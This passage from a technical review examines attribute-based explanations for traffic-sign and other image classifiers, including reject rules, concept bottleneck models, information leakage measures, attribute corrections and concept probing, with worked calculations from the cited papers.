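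M-CDIA's wiring allows its class decision to depend on the attributes, but Kronenberger and Haselhoff did not test whether it does. They could have done so, for example, by switching off the "8" that the class output receives for an 80 sign.

The attribute figures, 85 to 90%, presumably count the signs for which the whole list of attributes is right. They would be poor as averages over single attributes. The list has 32 attributes, counting each colour once, and an 80 sign has five of them, so an output that always answered "absent" would be right about the other 27, or 84%. If the figures do count whole lists, every model's attribute outputs are less accurate than a lookup of the attributes that belong to its predicted class. M-CDIA's attribute outputs are right on 88.28% of signs, whereas the lookup would be right on at least 98.04% of real signs.

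### How the reject rule works

Kronenberger and Haselhoff use the predicted attributes to check the predicted class. For each class, they define necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary attribute must be present if the class is right, as the digit 8 must be for "speed limit 80". A sufficient attribute, such as the bicycle symbol, belongs to only one class, so finding it is enough to infer that class. Ŷ is the set of all classes whose conditions the predicted attributes meet. The rule accepts the predicted class ŷ if Ŷ contains only ŷ, and rejects it otherwise.

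The possible outcomes follow a scheme by the logician Nuel Belnap, who distinguished four states of information about a statement: evidence only for it ("True"), only against it ("False"), both for and against it ("Both"), or neither ("None"). Only "True" leads to acceptance.

The paper works through three cases. In the first, the network predicts "speed limit 80" with the attributes round, red and white, 8 and 0. Only the 80 limit fits these attributes, so the rule accepts the prediction. In the second, the network predicts the same class but not the attribute 8. The attributes meet no class's conditions, so Ŷ is empty and the rule rejects the prediction under "None". In the third, the network predicts the bicycle sign with the attributes triangle, red and white, bicycle symbol and uneven-road symbol. The two symbols are each sufficient for a different class, so the rule rejects the prediction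 under "Both". The paper doesn't work through a case of "False", which would arise if the network predicted the 80 limit but the attributes fitted only the 50 limit.

The second and third cases show an advantage over a confidence score alone, since the user learns whether the system declined to answer because the 8 was missing or because two symbols contradicted each other. But that reason concerns the attribute outputs. In M-FI, the class output may have identified the 8 even though the "8" output missed it.

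Some signs are hard to tell apart with this rule. A list with the digits 1, 2 and 0 includes every attribute of a 20 sign or a 100 sign, so distinguishing a 120 sign from them also requires conditions on absent attributes. "Turn left" and "turn right" have the same attributes and should always appear in Ŷ together, so the rule as written would reject both, however accurate the attribute outputs were. The paper doesn't list the conditions for each class, so it's unclear how it handles these signs.

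### How many errors the rule catches

Kronenberger and Haselhoff report how often each model rejects and how accurate its accepted answers are. From these figures we can calculate how many correct and wrong answers the rule rejected. M-FI classifies 92.34% of signs correctly, so it makes 766 errors in 10,000 signs. It rejects 15.05%, or 1,505 signs, and accepts the other 8,495. Of the accepted answers, 98.14% are correct and 158 are wrong. The rule therefore rejected 608 of the 766 errors, along with 897 signs that the model had classified correctly. The same calculation gives the counts in the other rows, where rounding may shift a count by one or two.

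| Model | Rejection rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Errors rejected, per 10,000 signs | Correct answers rejected, per 10,000 signs | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FI | 15.05% | 98.14% | 608 of 766 | 897 | 79% |
| M-IACD | 12.64% | 95.33% | 517 of 925 | 747 | 56% |
| M-DACD | 10.15% | 95.29% | 374 of 797 | 641 | 47% |
| M-CDIA | 11.72% | 99.35% | 139 of 196 | 1,033 | 71% |
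| M-CDDA | 10.22% | 99.27% | 148 of 214 | 874 | 69% |

Before rejection, M-FI and M-DACD make almost the same number of errors, but M-FI catches 79% of them and M-DACD 47%. M-FI also rejects more signs, which would catch more errors even if it chose them at random, but this explains little of the gap. If M-DACD rejected another 490 signs at random to match M-FI, it would catch about 23 more errors and reach 50%.

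Kronenberger and Haselhoff recommend M-CDIA, which is the best of the five models for a user who wants few mistakes. The rule misses only 57 of M-CDIA's errors per 10,000 signs, compared with 158 for M-FI. But with M-CDIA the rule also rejects more than seven correct answers for every error it prevents, compared with about one and a half with M-FI. They don't compare their rule with the obvious alternative of rejecting the answers with the lowest class probability, so it is hard to tell whether the attributes add anything to the class output.

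The rejected signs also bear on whether the class depends on the attributes. M-CDIA's class is right for 99.35% of the answers the rule accepts and 88% of those it rejects (1,033 of 1,172). So the class is usually right even when the attribute list is incomplete or contradictory, presumably with the help of the image features. Attribute errors and class errors can occur together even when the class doesn't depend on the attributes. In M-FI, whose class output never receives the attributes, accuracy falls further, from 98% to 60%. Blurred or dark images can cause both kinds of error, so the drop in M-CDIA is not evidence that its class output uses the attributes.

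### Why attributes derived from the class share its mistakes

Suppose M-IACD mistakes an 80 for a 50. Its attribute outputs receive the class prediction "50" together with the image features. Nearly every real sign of that class in training had a 5 and none had an 8, so the class input favours the 5, while the image features may favour the 8. If the class input has the stronger effect, the network predicts round, red and white, 5 and 0. These attributes match only the 50 limit, so the rule accepts the wrong answer and the user gets an explanation consistent with it.

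Teacher forcing probably makes this worse, because the class input was always correct in the first iterations and the attribute outputs could learn to rely on it. The links in M-DACD may add to the problem. They help the attributes form a combination that occurs on real signs, which reduces rejections, but the rule can't detect an error when the attributes all match the wrong class. This happens in 423 of M-DACD's 797 errors, more than half.

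Hendricks and colleagues distinguish visual explanations from class definitions, which are relevant to the class but not necessarily to the image. An attribute list that follows the predicted class is a definition of that class whether the prediction is right or wrong, though nobody notices when it is right.

A lookup table that returned the attributes listed for the predicted class would score higher on attribute accuracy than any of the five models. But its attributes would always agree with that class, so they could never be used to catch an error. Measuring attribute accuracy against class-level labels therefore favours the dependence on the predicted class that makes attributes useless as a check.

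In every column of the published figures, the rejection rate and the attribute accuracy add up to exactly 100%. For M-FI, for instance, they are 15.05% and 84.95%. The paper does not explain this. One would expect the two numbers to be related but not to add up exactly, because attribute accuracy should compare the predicted attributes with the true ones, whereas the rejection rule compares them with the predicted class.

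M-DACD's reported attribute accuracy of 89.85% is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of accuracy. If the rule accepts an answer whenever both the class and the whole attribute list are right, completely correct lists can occur only among the 8,562 correct answers it accepted and the 374 errors it rejected, since an accepted error has a list that fits the wrong class. That makes at most 8,936 correct lists in 10,000, or 89.36%. The assumption could fail for signs such as "turn left", whose correct lists fit two classes. More simply, the reported figure may be the share of signs on which the attributes support the predicted class. It would then measure agreement rather than correctness, and M-DACD's first place would be weak evidence of how well it detects colours and shapes.

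### Separate attribute detectors

If shared information is the problem, one remedy is to detect the attributes with separate models. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) did this for 12 types of German sign in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Their system, KEMLP, combines a main classifier with separate detectors for properties such as colour, shape and content. It also uses necessary and sufficient attributes, but as weighted votes: each satisfied rule adds to a class's score, and reliable detectors get more weight. KEMLP can therefore correct an answer that Kronenberger and Haselhoff's rule could only reject.

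Gürel and colleagues prove that enough detectors of this kind will make the system accurate even if an attacker always fools the main classifier. In the simplest version of the theorem, with n detectors for sufficient attributes and n for necessary ones, accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a detector gives the evidence it should and ε is how often it gives misleading evidence. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, one detector of each type guarantees 72% and five of each guarantee 99.8%.

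The proof assumes that, given the true class, the models make their errors independently of one another. This assumption can easily fail. M-FI's class and attribute outputs are independent in the formula's sense, yet 21% of its class errors still come with a matching attribute list, probably because both outputs use the same convolutional layers and the same blurred image. Separate networks remove the shared layers but not the shared image, so ten detectors can all misread the same smudged 8, and their agreement is then no better evidence than a single reading.

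The detectors helped most when someone had tampered with the images. On clean images, the main classifier got 99.38% right and the full system 98.28%. When Gürel and colleagues added small pixel changes designed to mislead the main classifier, its accuracy fell to 43.13% at a moderate strength, while the system kept 71.76%. Against stickers and similar physical attacks on stop signs, the system raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%, though the percentages in that test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests it used only about 40 images. The attacks behind these figures targeted only the main classifier, which favoured the system because the attacker ignored the detectors. On clean images, the system improved only classifiers that were already weak, such as one whose accuracy on clean stop-sign images had dropped to 62.5% after training against attacks.

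Rezaei (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features*, checks the class without a trained attribute detector. A detection network draws a box around a sign and predicts its class. Another procedure then turns the image into black and white regions, and the system compares the region inside the box with a template for that class. The average difference runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a perfect negative. Because the procedure sometimes swaps black and white, the system treats values up to 0.27 and from 0.72 as matches and the rest as mismatches. Mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.680 to 0.713 with this check, and to 0.697 when Rezaei instead used the shape comparison only during training. The test covered ten German sign classes and 300 images, made by pasting signs into street scenes,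 and the thresholds came from the same experimental dataset, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Does the gain recur in stronger classifiers?

M-CDIA scored almost six points higher than its reference model. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, started from a much better baseline and found no comparable gain. They labelled the German signs with colour, shape, symbol and text, and trained a network whose class prediction depends on those attributes alone. It classified 99.944% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.939% for an ordinary network. The difference is a fifth of one image in a test set of about 3,900. When they let the system learn the relations between attributes and classes from data instead of writing them by hand, it scored 99.888%.

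These scores may also be too high. Chen and colleagues split the benchmark's 39,209 training images in a ratio of 8:1:1 and don't mention keeping images of the same physical sign in the same subset, so the test set may contain near-copies of training images. Because almost every answer was already correct, adding attributes could hardly have raised the scores.

*Navigating in the Dark* (Mishra, Agarwal and Lone, 2025) presents a dataset of about 14,000 signs from Indian roads, collected mostly at night and divided into 41 classes, and a classifier for them called LENS-Net. LENS-Net uses CLIP to compute a general description of the image, then estimates from it how much the sign resembles each of four shapes and seven colours. It chooses a class by combining these estimates with the description itself and a few text prompts. As in M-CDIA, the class prediction uses shape and colour along with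 the rest of the image information.

In the first version of the paper, LENS-Net led every comparison, with an accuracy of 88.59% against 85.21% for the next best system. The revised version adds stronger competitors, and LENS-Net's accuracy of 88.38% is slightly below that of EfficientNet-B0, a general-purpose image classifier (89.12%), and YOLO-TS, a sign detector (89.70%). LENS-Net still leads in precision and recall averaged over classes, which weight rare and common signs equally. More than half the classes in this dataset have fewer than 100 examples, so LENS-Net seems to do better on rare signs but not overall.

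Mishra and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Without the shape and colour module, average precision fell by 3.92 points and average recall by 3.36. Removing the text prompts lowered them by 2.21 and 1.84 points, and using simple concatenation instead of the mechanism that combines the inputs lowered them by 5.0 and 3.18. The module therefore helps, but this doesn't establish that knowledge of shape and colour is the reason. Like the attribute branches in M-CDIA, it adds parameters. It also computes its estimates from the same CLIP description that the rest of the classifier receives, so it adds no new information about the image. The training loss scores only the class of the sign, so it doesn't require the module's "octagon" value to be high for octagons.

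## Attributes as the only route to the class: concept bottleneck models and leakage

The class outputs of M-CDIA and LENS-Net receive image features as well as attributes, so they could reach the right class while ignoring the attributes. A concept bottleneck model predicts attributes from the image and computes the class from those predictions alone. When it labels a sign "speed limit 80", the label can depend only on the numbers it has assigned to "red border", "digit 8" and the other attributes. But these numbers often contain information about the image beyond the named attributes, and the class may depend on that extra information.

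### Three ways to train the same two functions

Koh and colleagues write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

In a concept bottleneck model, the function g turns the image x into one value per attribute, and f turns those values into a class. Usually g is a large network and f a small one. For birds, f just computes a weighted sum of the attribute values as the score for each species. Engineers can convert almost any classifier into this form by resizing one layer to have one activation per attribute and training that layer on attribute labels. Some instead add a bottleneck to an already trained network.

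Each training image needs a class label y and attribute labels c. Koh and colleagues compare three training procedures. L_Y penalises wrong class predictions, L_C penalises wrong attribute predictions, and the sums run over the training images.

Independent: f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y), and g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

Sequential: g as above, then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint: f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)]

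In independent training, f learns from the annotated attributes and receives predicted ones only after training. In sequential training, f learns from the predictions of the trained g and can adapt to g's errors, for example by relying less on a digit that g often misses. Errors in the predicted class do not change g in either case. In joint training, these errors do change g, and λ sets how much the attribute labels count. At λ = 0, the labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary classifier.

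On the CUB bird photographs, the bottleneck cost some accuracy, and joint training won most of it back.

| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.5% | – |

Joint training is the best of the three procedures on these two columns. It is also the only one that rewards g for putting information about the species into the attribute values.

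### Correcting an attribute and recomputing the class

A bottleneck lets a user change an attribute value and see how this affects the predicted class. Suppose a model uses four attributes to distinguish two speed limits, and g predicts a 5 instead of an 8 for a photograph of a dirty 80 sign.

| Attribute | Predicted value | Weight for "50" | Weight for "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red border | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
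| Digit 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit 5 | 0.55 | 3 | −3 |
| Digit 8 | 0.40 | −3 | 3 |

The score for "50" is 0.95 + 0.98 + 3 × 0.55 − 3 × 0.40 = 2.38. The score for "80" is 0.95 + 0.98 − 3 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.48, so the model predicts 50. A user who notices "digit 5" in the explanation can set its value to 0. The scores become 0.73 and 3.13, and the prediction changes to 80.

The red border adds the same amount to the scores of this class and its nearest rival, so even when the bottleneck works perfectly, not every attribute on the list is a reason to prefer this class to that rival.

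The same correction would not change the predicted class in a network such as M-FI, which does not compute its class output from its attribute outputs. Koh and colleagues also trained a bird network of this kind. It classified 83.8% of the birds correctly, more than any of their bottleneck models.

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted attributes with annotated ones. Their better evidence comes from 36,369 knee X-rays. The models predict ten features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and use them to grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-step scale. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

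For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, because a person who looks at the wing can name its colour at once. They replaced only attributes of parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups, chosen in random order, had been corrected. They call these results optimistic, since the corrections assume that all birds of a species look alike. Using the same attribute labels for every bird of a species also means that the corrections can reveal the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that a small network given the true values of all 112 attributes always names the species correctly. Each correction therefore gives the model information about the species label. The X-ray labels describe individual images, so two knees with the same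 grade can have different features.

Independently trained models responded best to corrections because their f had learned from true attribute values. In the other bird models, f receives raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so there is no obvious number to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues entered the 95th percentile of the training scores for a present attribute and the 5th for an absent one. A joint model that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its species accuracy was 77.6% instead of 80.1%.

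One X-ray model performed slightly worse when researchers replaced its predicted attribute values with the true ones. Its attribute predictor and the classifier f, which predicts the class from those values, had been trained jointly with a small λ, so the attribute labels had little weight. If f used the values only as measurements of the named features, the true values should have helped.

### How "red border" can carry the class

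Imagine a jointly trained model with "red border" as its only attribute. It has to tell 50 signs from 80 signs, all of which have red borders, so the attribute should be useless. But g can learn to output 0.83 for an 80 sign and 0.79 for a 50 sign, and f can learn the scores

score(80) = 100 · (r − 0.81)

score(50) = −100 · (r − 0.81)

where r is the value for "red border". An 80 sign scores 2 against −2, and a 50 sign the reverse. The explanation says "red border" for both, which is correct, and the attribute accuracy is 100%. The class does depend on the value named "red border", but the part that decides it has nothing to do with redness. This is leakage: the predicted value contains information that goes beyond the attribute.

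Suppose a user correctly confirms that a 50 sign has a red border and sets r to 1. The score for "80" rises to 19, so the model changes its answer from right to wrong.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by reducing each model's bottleneck to a single attribute, which should have made its predictions worse. They used the same knee X-rays and, for comparison, also predicted the grade from the attribute's true value. The table gives the typical error, in grades, for two of the ten attributes and for all ten together.

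| Model | Attribute 1 only | Attribute 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Across the ten attributes, the joint model's error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, while the true values gave errors from 0.59 to 0.80. A model limited to one attribute cannot beat that attribute's true value by so much unless the number it passes on also contains other information about the knee. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that in the joint model "there is no concept bottleneck". Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which uses no attributes, had an error of 0.441 on these X-rays. The joint model with only attribute 10 matches it, so it is in effect an ordinary network whose last number is named after a clinical feature.

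The other two procedures stay much closer to the true values, but for attribute 1 even the independent model does slightly better with predicted values than with true ones, at 0.58 against 0.62. f is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from its inputs. The annotated feature is a whole-number grade, whereas g can output 1.6, and a value between two grades probably carries extra information about how diseased the knee is. If so, some leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it.

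Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the pixels behind each attribute, but the one-attribute experiment is stronger evidence because it compares each model with a limit that a bottleneck without leakage should not exceed by much.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Attribute accuracy does not reveal leakage, so researchers measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before the attributes are known. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing attribute c reduces it. Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted attribute carries more information about the class than the true attribute does. In interconcept leakage, two predicted attributes carry more information about each other than the true ones do.

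For attribute i, with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, they define the concepts-task leakage score as

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

For example, a dataset might contain four equally common signs: the 50 limit, the 80 limit, "turn left" and "turn right". Identifying a sign takes two yes-or-no answers, so H(y) is 2 bits. The true value of "red border" separates the two speed limits from the two blue arrows, so I(c; y) is 1 bit, or half of H(y). If the model predicts 0.83 for every 80 sign, 0.79 for every 50 sign and 0.05 for both arrows, the predicted value identifies each speed limit exactly and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between the arrows. Half the signs are arrows, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, and I(ĉ; y) is 1.5 bits, or three quarters of H(y). The attribute's score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The model's overall score is the average over all its attributes.

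The interconcept score compares attributes i and j in the same way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A true red border makes the digit 8 more likely but not certain, and the second term is 0.35. The predicted red value of 0.83 fully determines whether the digit is 8. If the "digit 8" output is always right, the first term is 0.74 and the score is 0.39. In real models the values vary from image to image, so Parisini and colleagues must estimate these quantities from a sample.

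Parisini and colleagues also trained pairs of models that conventional scores do not distinguish. In one pair, the images are computer-generated scenes with a coloured object in a coloured room, and the attributes describe the colours and the object's size, shape and orientation. Both models got 100% of the attributes and classes right. They differed only in λ, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. When they replaced all the predicted attribute values with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no class accuracy, while the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points. The leakage scores did distinguish the two models. A model can therefore predict every attribute correctly and still lose much of its class accuracy when it receives the attributes alone.

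Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the loss of accuracy under full correction ranged from 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 for the coloured scenes, and was 0.72 for birds. Leakage was worse when attribute supervision was weak and when g passed on unbounded raw scores instead of probabilities. Removing attributes that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The researchers also attribute leakage to an f that is too simple for the true relation between attributes and class. If the class depends on a combination of attributes that f cannot compute, g can compute it and pass on the result as an attribute's value.

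A low score does not prove that a model uses its attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives concepts-task scores of 0.0523 for a plain concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an energy-based variant called ECBM. ECBM scores close to zero because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its attributes, so its attribute values, like M-FI's, don't have to encode the class.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-based Methods*, propose a measure that considers all the attributes at once:

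I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

One measure of leakage is how much the predicted attribute values help predict the class when all the true values are already known. It is estimated by training one classifier on the true attributes and another on the true and predicted attributes together, then comparing how well the two predict the class. The measure was tested mainly on synthetic data, where it generally fell as leakage was reduced.

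This measure can miss leakage in road sign models. If every class has a unique row in the attribute table, the true attributes already identify the class, so H(y | c) is zero and the measure is zero for any model. In the example with four signs, a red border and an 8 already identify the sign as an 80, so the hidden code in 0.83 and 0.79 does not raise the measure. The score of Parisini and colleagues does detect the code, because it compares each attribute with its own true value.

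### Binary values, independent training and separate modules

The simplest remedy is to round each attribute to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Both 0.83 and 0.79 become 1, so the difference between them can no longer carry information about the class. If the rounded values match the annotations on every image, no leakage is possible, because f receives only the true attributes. Wrong values, however, can still leak the class. If g predicts "no red border" for signs with a limit of 50 but for no other speed limit signs, that error indicates that the limit is 50.

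Reports on how much binary values leak contradict each other. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Mahinpei and colleagues found that binary values leak, but less than continuous ones. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite their study for the opposite result. Rounding continuous values to binary ones can only discard information, so the first account must be right for any one trained network. If two networks are trained differently, either could leak more. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores near zero for models that combined binary values with independent training.

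Independent training removes the reward for encoding extra class information in the attribute predictions. Compared with joint training, it lowers species accuracy on birds by about four percentage points and raises the typical error on X-rays from 0.418 to 0.435. Class information can still enter through the labels, such as CUB's "grey legs" label for birds whose legs are hidden. This is not leakage by the definitions above, because the label itself is a fact about the species.

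Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, give every attribute of the German signs its own network. Their modules for colours, shapes, digits and symbols share no layers. The simplest way they combine the outputs requires no training. The system picks the class whose row in the attribute table is closest to the list of attribute values from the modules.

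Before training any modules, Heidemann and colleagues found a weakness in the table. The yield sign is a white triangle with a red border and no symbol, so it differed from most warning signs in just one attribute. If the module for a warning sign's symbol missed it, the system would classify the sign as "yield". They split "triangular" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which increased the difference to three attributes and the number of modules to 44.

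The modules' balanced accuracy averaged 97.6%. The lowest was 83.3%, for the arrow pointing to the bottom left, and the highest was 99.996%, for the word "STOP". The next table gives the share of test signs that the system classified correctly.

| How the system picks the class | Binary values | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Closest row in the table | 96.01% | 97.66% |
| Decision tree | 96.27% | 96.10% |
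| Random forest | 96.53% | 97.04% |

With the closest-row method, rounding the values to binary loses 1.65 points. The continuous values must help by indicating how confident each module is, not by carrying a learned code, because the rows contain only zeros and ones and nothing in the method could have learned that 0.83 means "80". For example, scores of 0.55 for a 5 and 0.40 for an 8 indicate that the digit is uncertain, and rounding discards this information. So continuous values do not necessarily leak, and an f that cannot learn hidden codes can still benefit from them.

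Separate modules are also easier to repair. Heidemann and colleagues retrained four weak modules with signs from African, Arabic and Belgian datasets, which didn't need to have the same classes as the German one. The module for the exclamation mark on the general warning sign improved from 91.1% to 95.5%, and class accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%. That class accuracy is still below the average person's score in the 2011 competition. The paper gives no result for an ordinary network trained in the same way, so it is unclear how much accuracy the modular design loses. The loss may be small, since Chen and colleagues' attribute-only sign network matched its ordinary counterpart, though probably on an easier test.

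Even a separate module may respond to something other than its attribute: the one for "STOP" could reach almost 100% by detecting the octagon.

### The dispute over removing leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each value to be enough to predict its attribute but allows it to contain other information too. In principle, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

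One of their experiments shows the consequences using images of an object with one of four shapes in a coloured room. The class is the shape, and the only attributes in the bottleneck are the object's colour and size. These carry almost no information about the shape, yet a jointly trained bottleneck model identified it in 100% of the test images. Two variants that base the class on binary attribute values identified it in 29.7%, not much better than guessing among four shapes. So nearly all of the jointly trained model's ability to identify the shape came from information in the "colour" and "size" values that was not about colour or size.

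To prevent this, Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the objective. It pulls each attribute's value towards a fixed target, for example +3 if the attribute is present and −3 if absent, so two signs with red borders get nearly the same value for that attribute. At its strongest setting, the term removed all measurable leakage in the coloured scenes, and class accuracy fell to 30.1%. On birds, the researchers gave the models only some of the attribute groups and measured how much the values revealed about the rest. The values from a plain bottleneck model revealed as much as those from an ordinary network. The strongest setting cut this by about a third and lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, while the mildest setting left it at 78.3%. Attribute accuracy hardly changed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost class accuracy should not count against the method, since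 it had come from information outside the attributes.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real attribute sets are usually incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. A model that sees only the listed attributes will then be inaccurate, and people will not use it. The paper therefore defends "benign" leakage, which must meet two conditions. Sufficiency means that the model keeps the class information the attributes lack. Localisation means that information about each attribute stays in the part of the model that a correction changes, so no second copy elsewhere conflicts with the user's correction.

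The main example is a hybrid model for birds, whose f receives 22 attribute values and 500 further activations with no assigned meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with an extra penalty for getting the species wrong when all 22 attributes were set to their true values. The hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that had only the 22 attributes. The two predicted the attributes almost equally well, and the hybrid responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two independent models trained from different random starting points. When the hybrid was trained without the extra penalty, the average was only 2.0.

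The accuracy gap is hard to dismiss, but missing attributes may not explain most of it. Parisini and colleagues trained a classifier on the true values of 22 bird attributes, apparently the same set, and it identified 83.6% of the birds. Their f was more flexible than the linear f in Espinosa Zarlenga's models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the independent model lost accuracy largely because it mispredicted the 22 attributes, and that the 500 extra activations make up for those errors as well as for the missing attributes.

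The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models reach their decisions in the same way. Five large weights on attributes can contribute less to a score than 500 small ones on everything else. Since f is linear, Espinosa Zarlenga could have added up the contributions to each bird's score separately for the attributes and for the other activations, which would have shown how much of each decision the attribute list covers. The accuracy gap alone suggests that for about a quarter of the birds, the right answer depended on something the list leaves out.

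Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete attributes, models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions either. This confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the bird's true species. If f receives only binary attributes, the list of those attributes contains everything the prediction depended on, even when the prediction is wrong. The list cannot fully account for the true species, but a faithful explanation only has to report what the output depended on. By that standard, the model without leakage has the better explanation, even though it is less accurate.

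Both sides use corrections as evidence, but a model can respond well to corrections and still have harmful leakage. Parisini and colleagues found this in concept embedding models, which represent each attribute by a vector of numbers instead of a single value. The model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Because training includes simulated corrections, the network can learn to put more information about the class into whichever vector is correct for the image. Correcting "red border" then improves the answer partly by selecting the vector that contains more information about the class. They detected this effect on birds and on one synthetic dataset, but not on three others.

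Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), again including Espinosa Zarlenga, limit the defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. This can happen because a correction changes an attribute but leaves the other activations as they were. Suppose one of these activations is on when dirt has probably made the "digit 8" output wrong, and f has learned to reverse the output whenever that activation is on. On a dirty 80 sign, the output is "no 8", f reverses it and the class is right. If a user then corrects the attribute to "8", the activation is still on, so f reverses the correct value and the class is wrong.

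The theorem establishes that such models exist, not that they are common. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone cannot ensure useful corrections, which also depend on what f has learned. The later paper's experiments are more damaging to the proposed training method, whose extra penalty covers only the case in which a user corrects every attribute, while a real user would check a few. Verghese and colleagues found that this penalty reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction, especially when attributes were missing. They therefore added another penalty that applies whenever correcting one more attribute increases the class error. With both penalties, harm from partial correction became much rarer and smaller, and the models kept their attribute and class accuracy. Neither penalty limits how much of the uncorrected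 answer comes from unnamed activations.

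## Attributes read out of a classifier that is already trained

Most image classifiers have neither a bottleneck nor attribute outputs, and retraining them to add either takes substantial resources. Researchers can instead look for attributes in the existing network's activations. They collect labelled examples of an attribute and find the direction in which the activations change when the attribute is present. Depending on what they do with that direction, the result supports a claim that the network encodes the attribute or a claim that it uses the attribute.

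### A probe for "red", step by step

For example, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, probed a network that classifies about 98% of the German benchmark's test images correctly. One of their attributes was a red ground, meaning a red main area like that of a stop sign. To build a probe, they freeze the network, so that nothing they do later can change its activations or its answers. They then run labelled images through it and record the activations of a chosen layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers, a, with the label "red" or "not red". A small classifier learns to predict the label from this list. In a simple version, it computes

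p(red) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If an image has two activations of 0.9 and 0.2, the weights are 4 and −1 and the constant is −2, then w·a + b is 1.4 and the probability of red is 80%. The last step is to measure the probe's accuracy on new images. Half of the test images have the attribute, so guessing scores 50%.

Probing needed little data for the networks and attributes that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tried. The probes' accuracy levelled off at around 200 training images when the attribute was relevant to the network's task, and those images could come from the network's own training set without a measurable loss of accuracy.

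A high accuracy is harder to interpret. A linear classifier given only the pixels predicted the sign attributes with 84% accuracy and the attributes in the other five datasets with 52 to 63%. A probe that scored 90% on signs would therefore be only six percentage points better than a classifier that used no network.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues labelled 200 training images of each sign class by hand, which makes their labels better evidence than labels copied from a class table. They marked the symbol "120" as present in only 146 images, presumably because the number was illegible in the rest of that class. They also marked a yellow ground in 262 images, although only one class is yellow by design, so at least 62 images of other signs must have looked yellow. A probe that recognised the class and looked up its attributes would get these images wrong.

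For most attributes, however, the class still predicts the label almost perfectly. For instance, all 200 stop signs are labelled as octagons. Only one of the ten sign attributes, whether the pole is visible, has no connection to the class. Probes for irrelevant attributes like this one needed more data and were clearly less accurate. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the network having no incentive to keep such information. But probes for the other nine attributes can use the class to predict the label, so their higher accuracy may partly reflect how well the network encodes the class.

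A trained network does not always contain the attributes in a form that is easy to read out. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary network for knee X-rays. The correlation between predicted and true attributes averaged 0.72, compared with 0.84 in their bottleneck models.

### Control tasks: the same probe on meaningless labels

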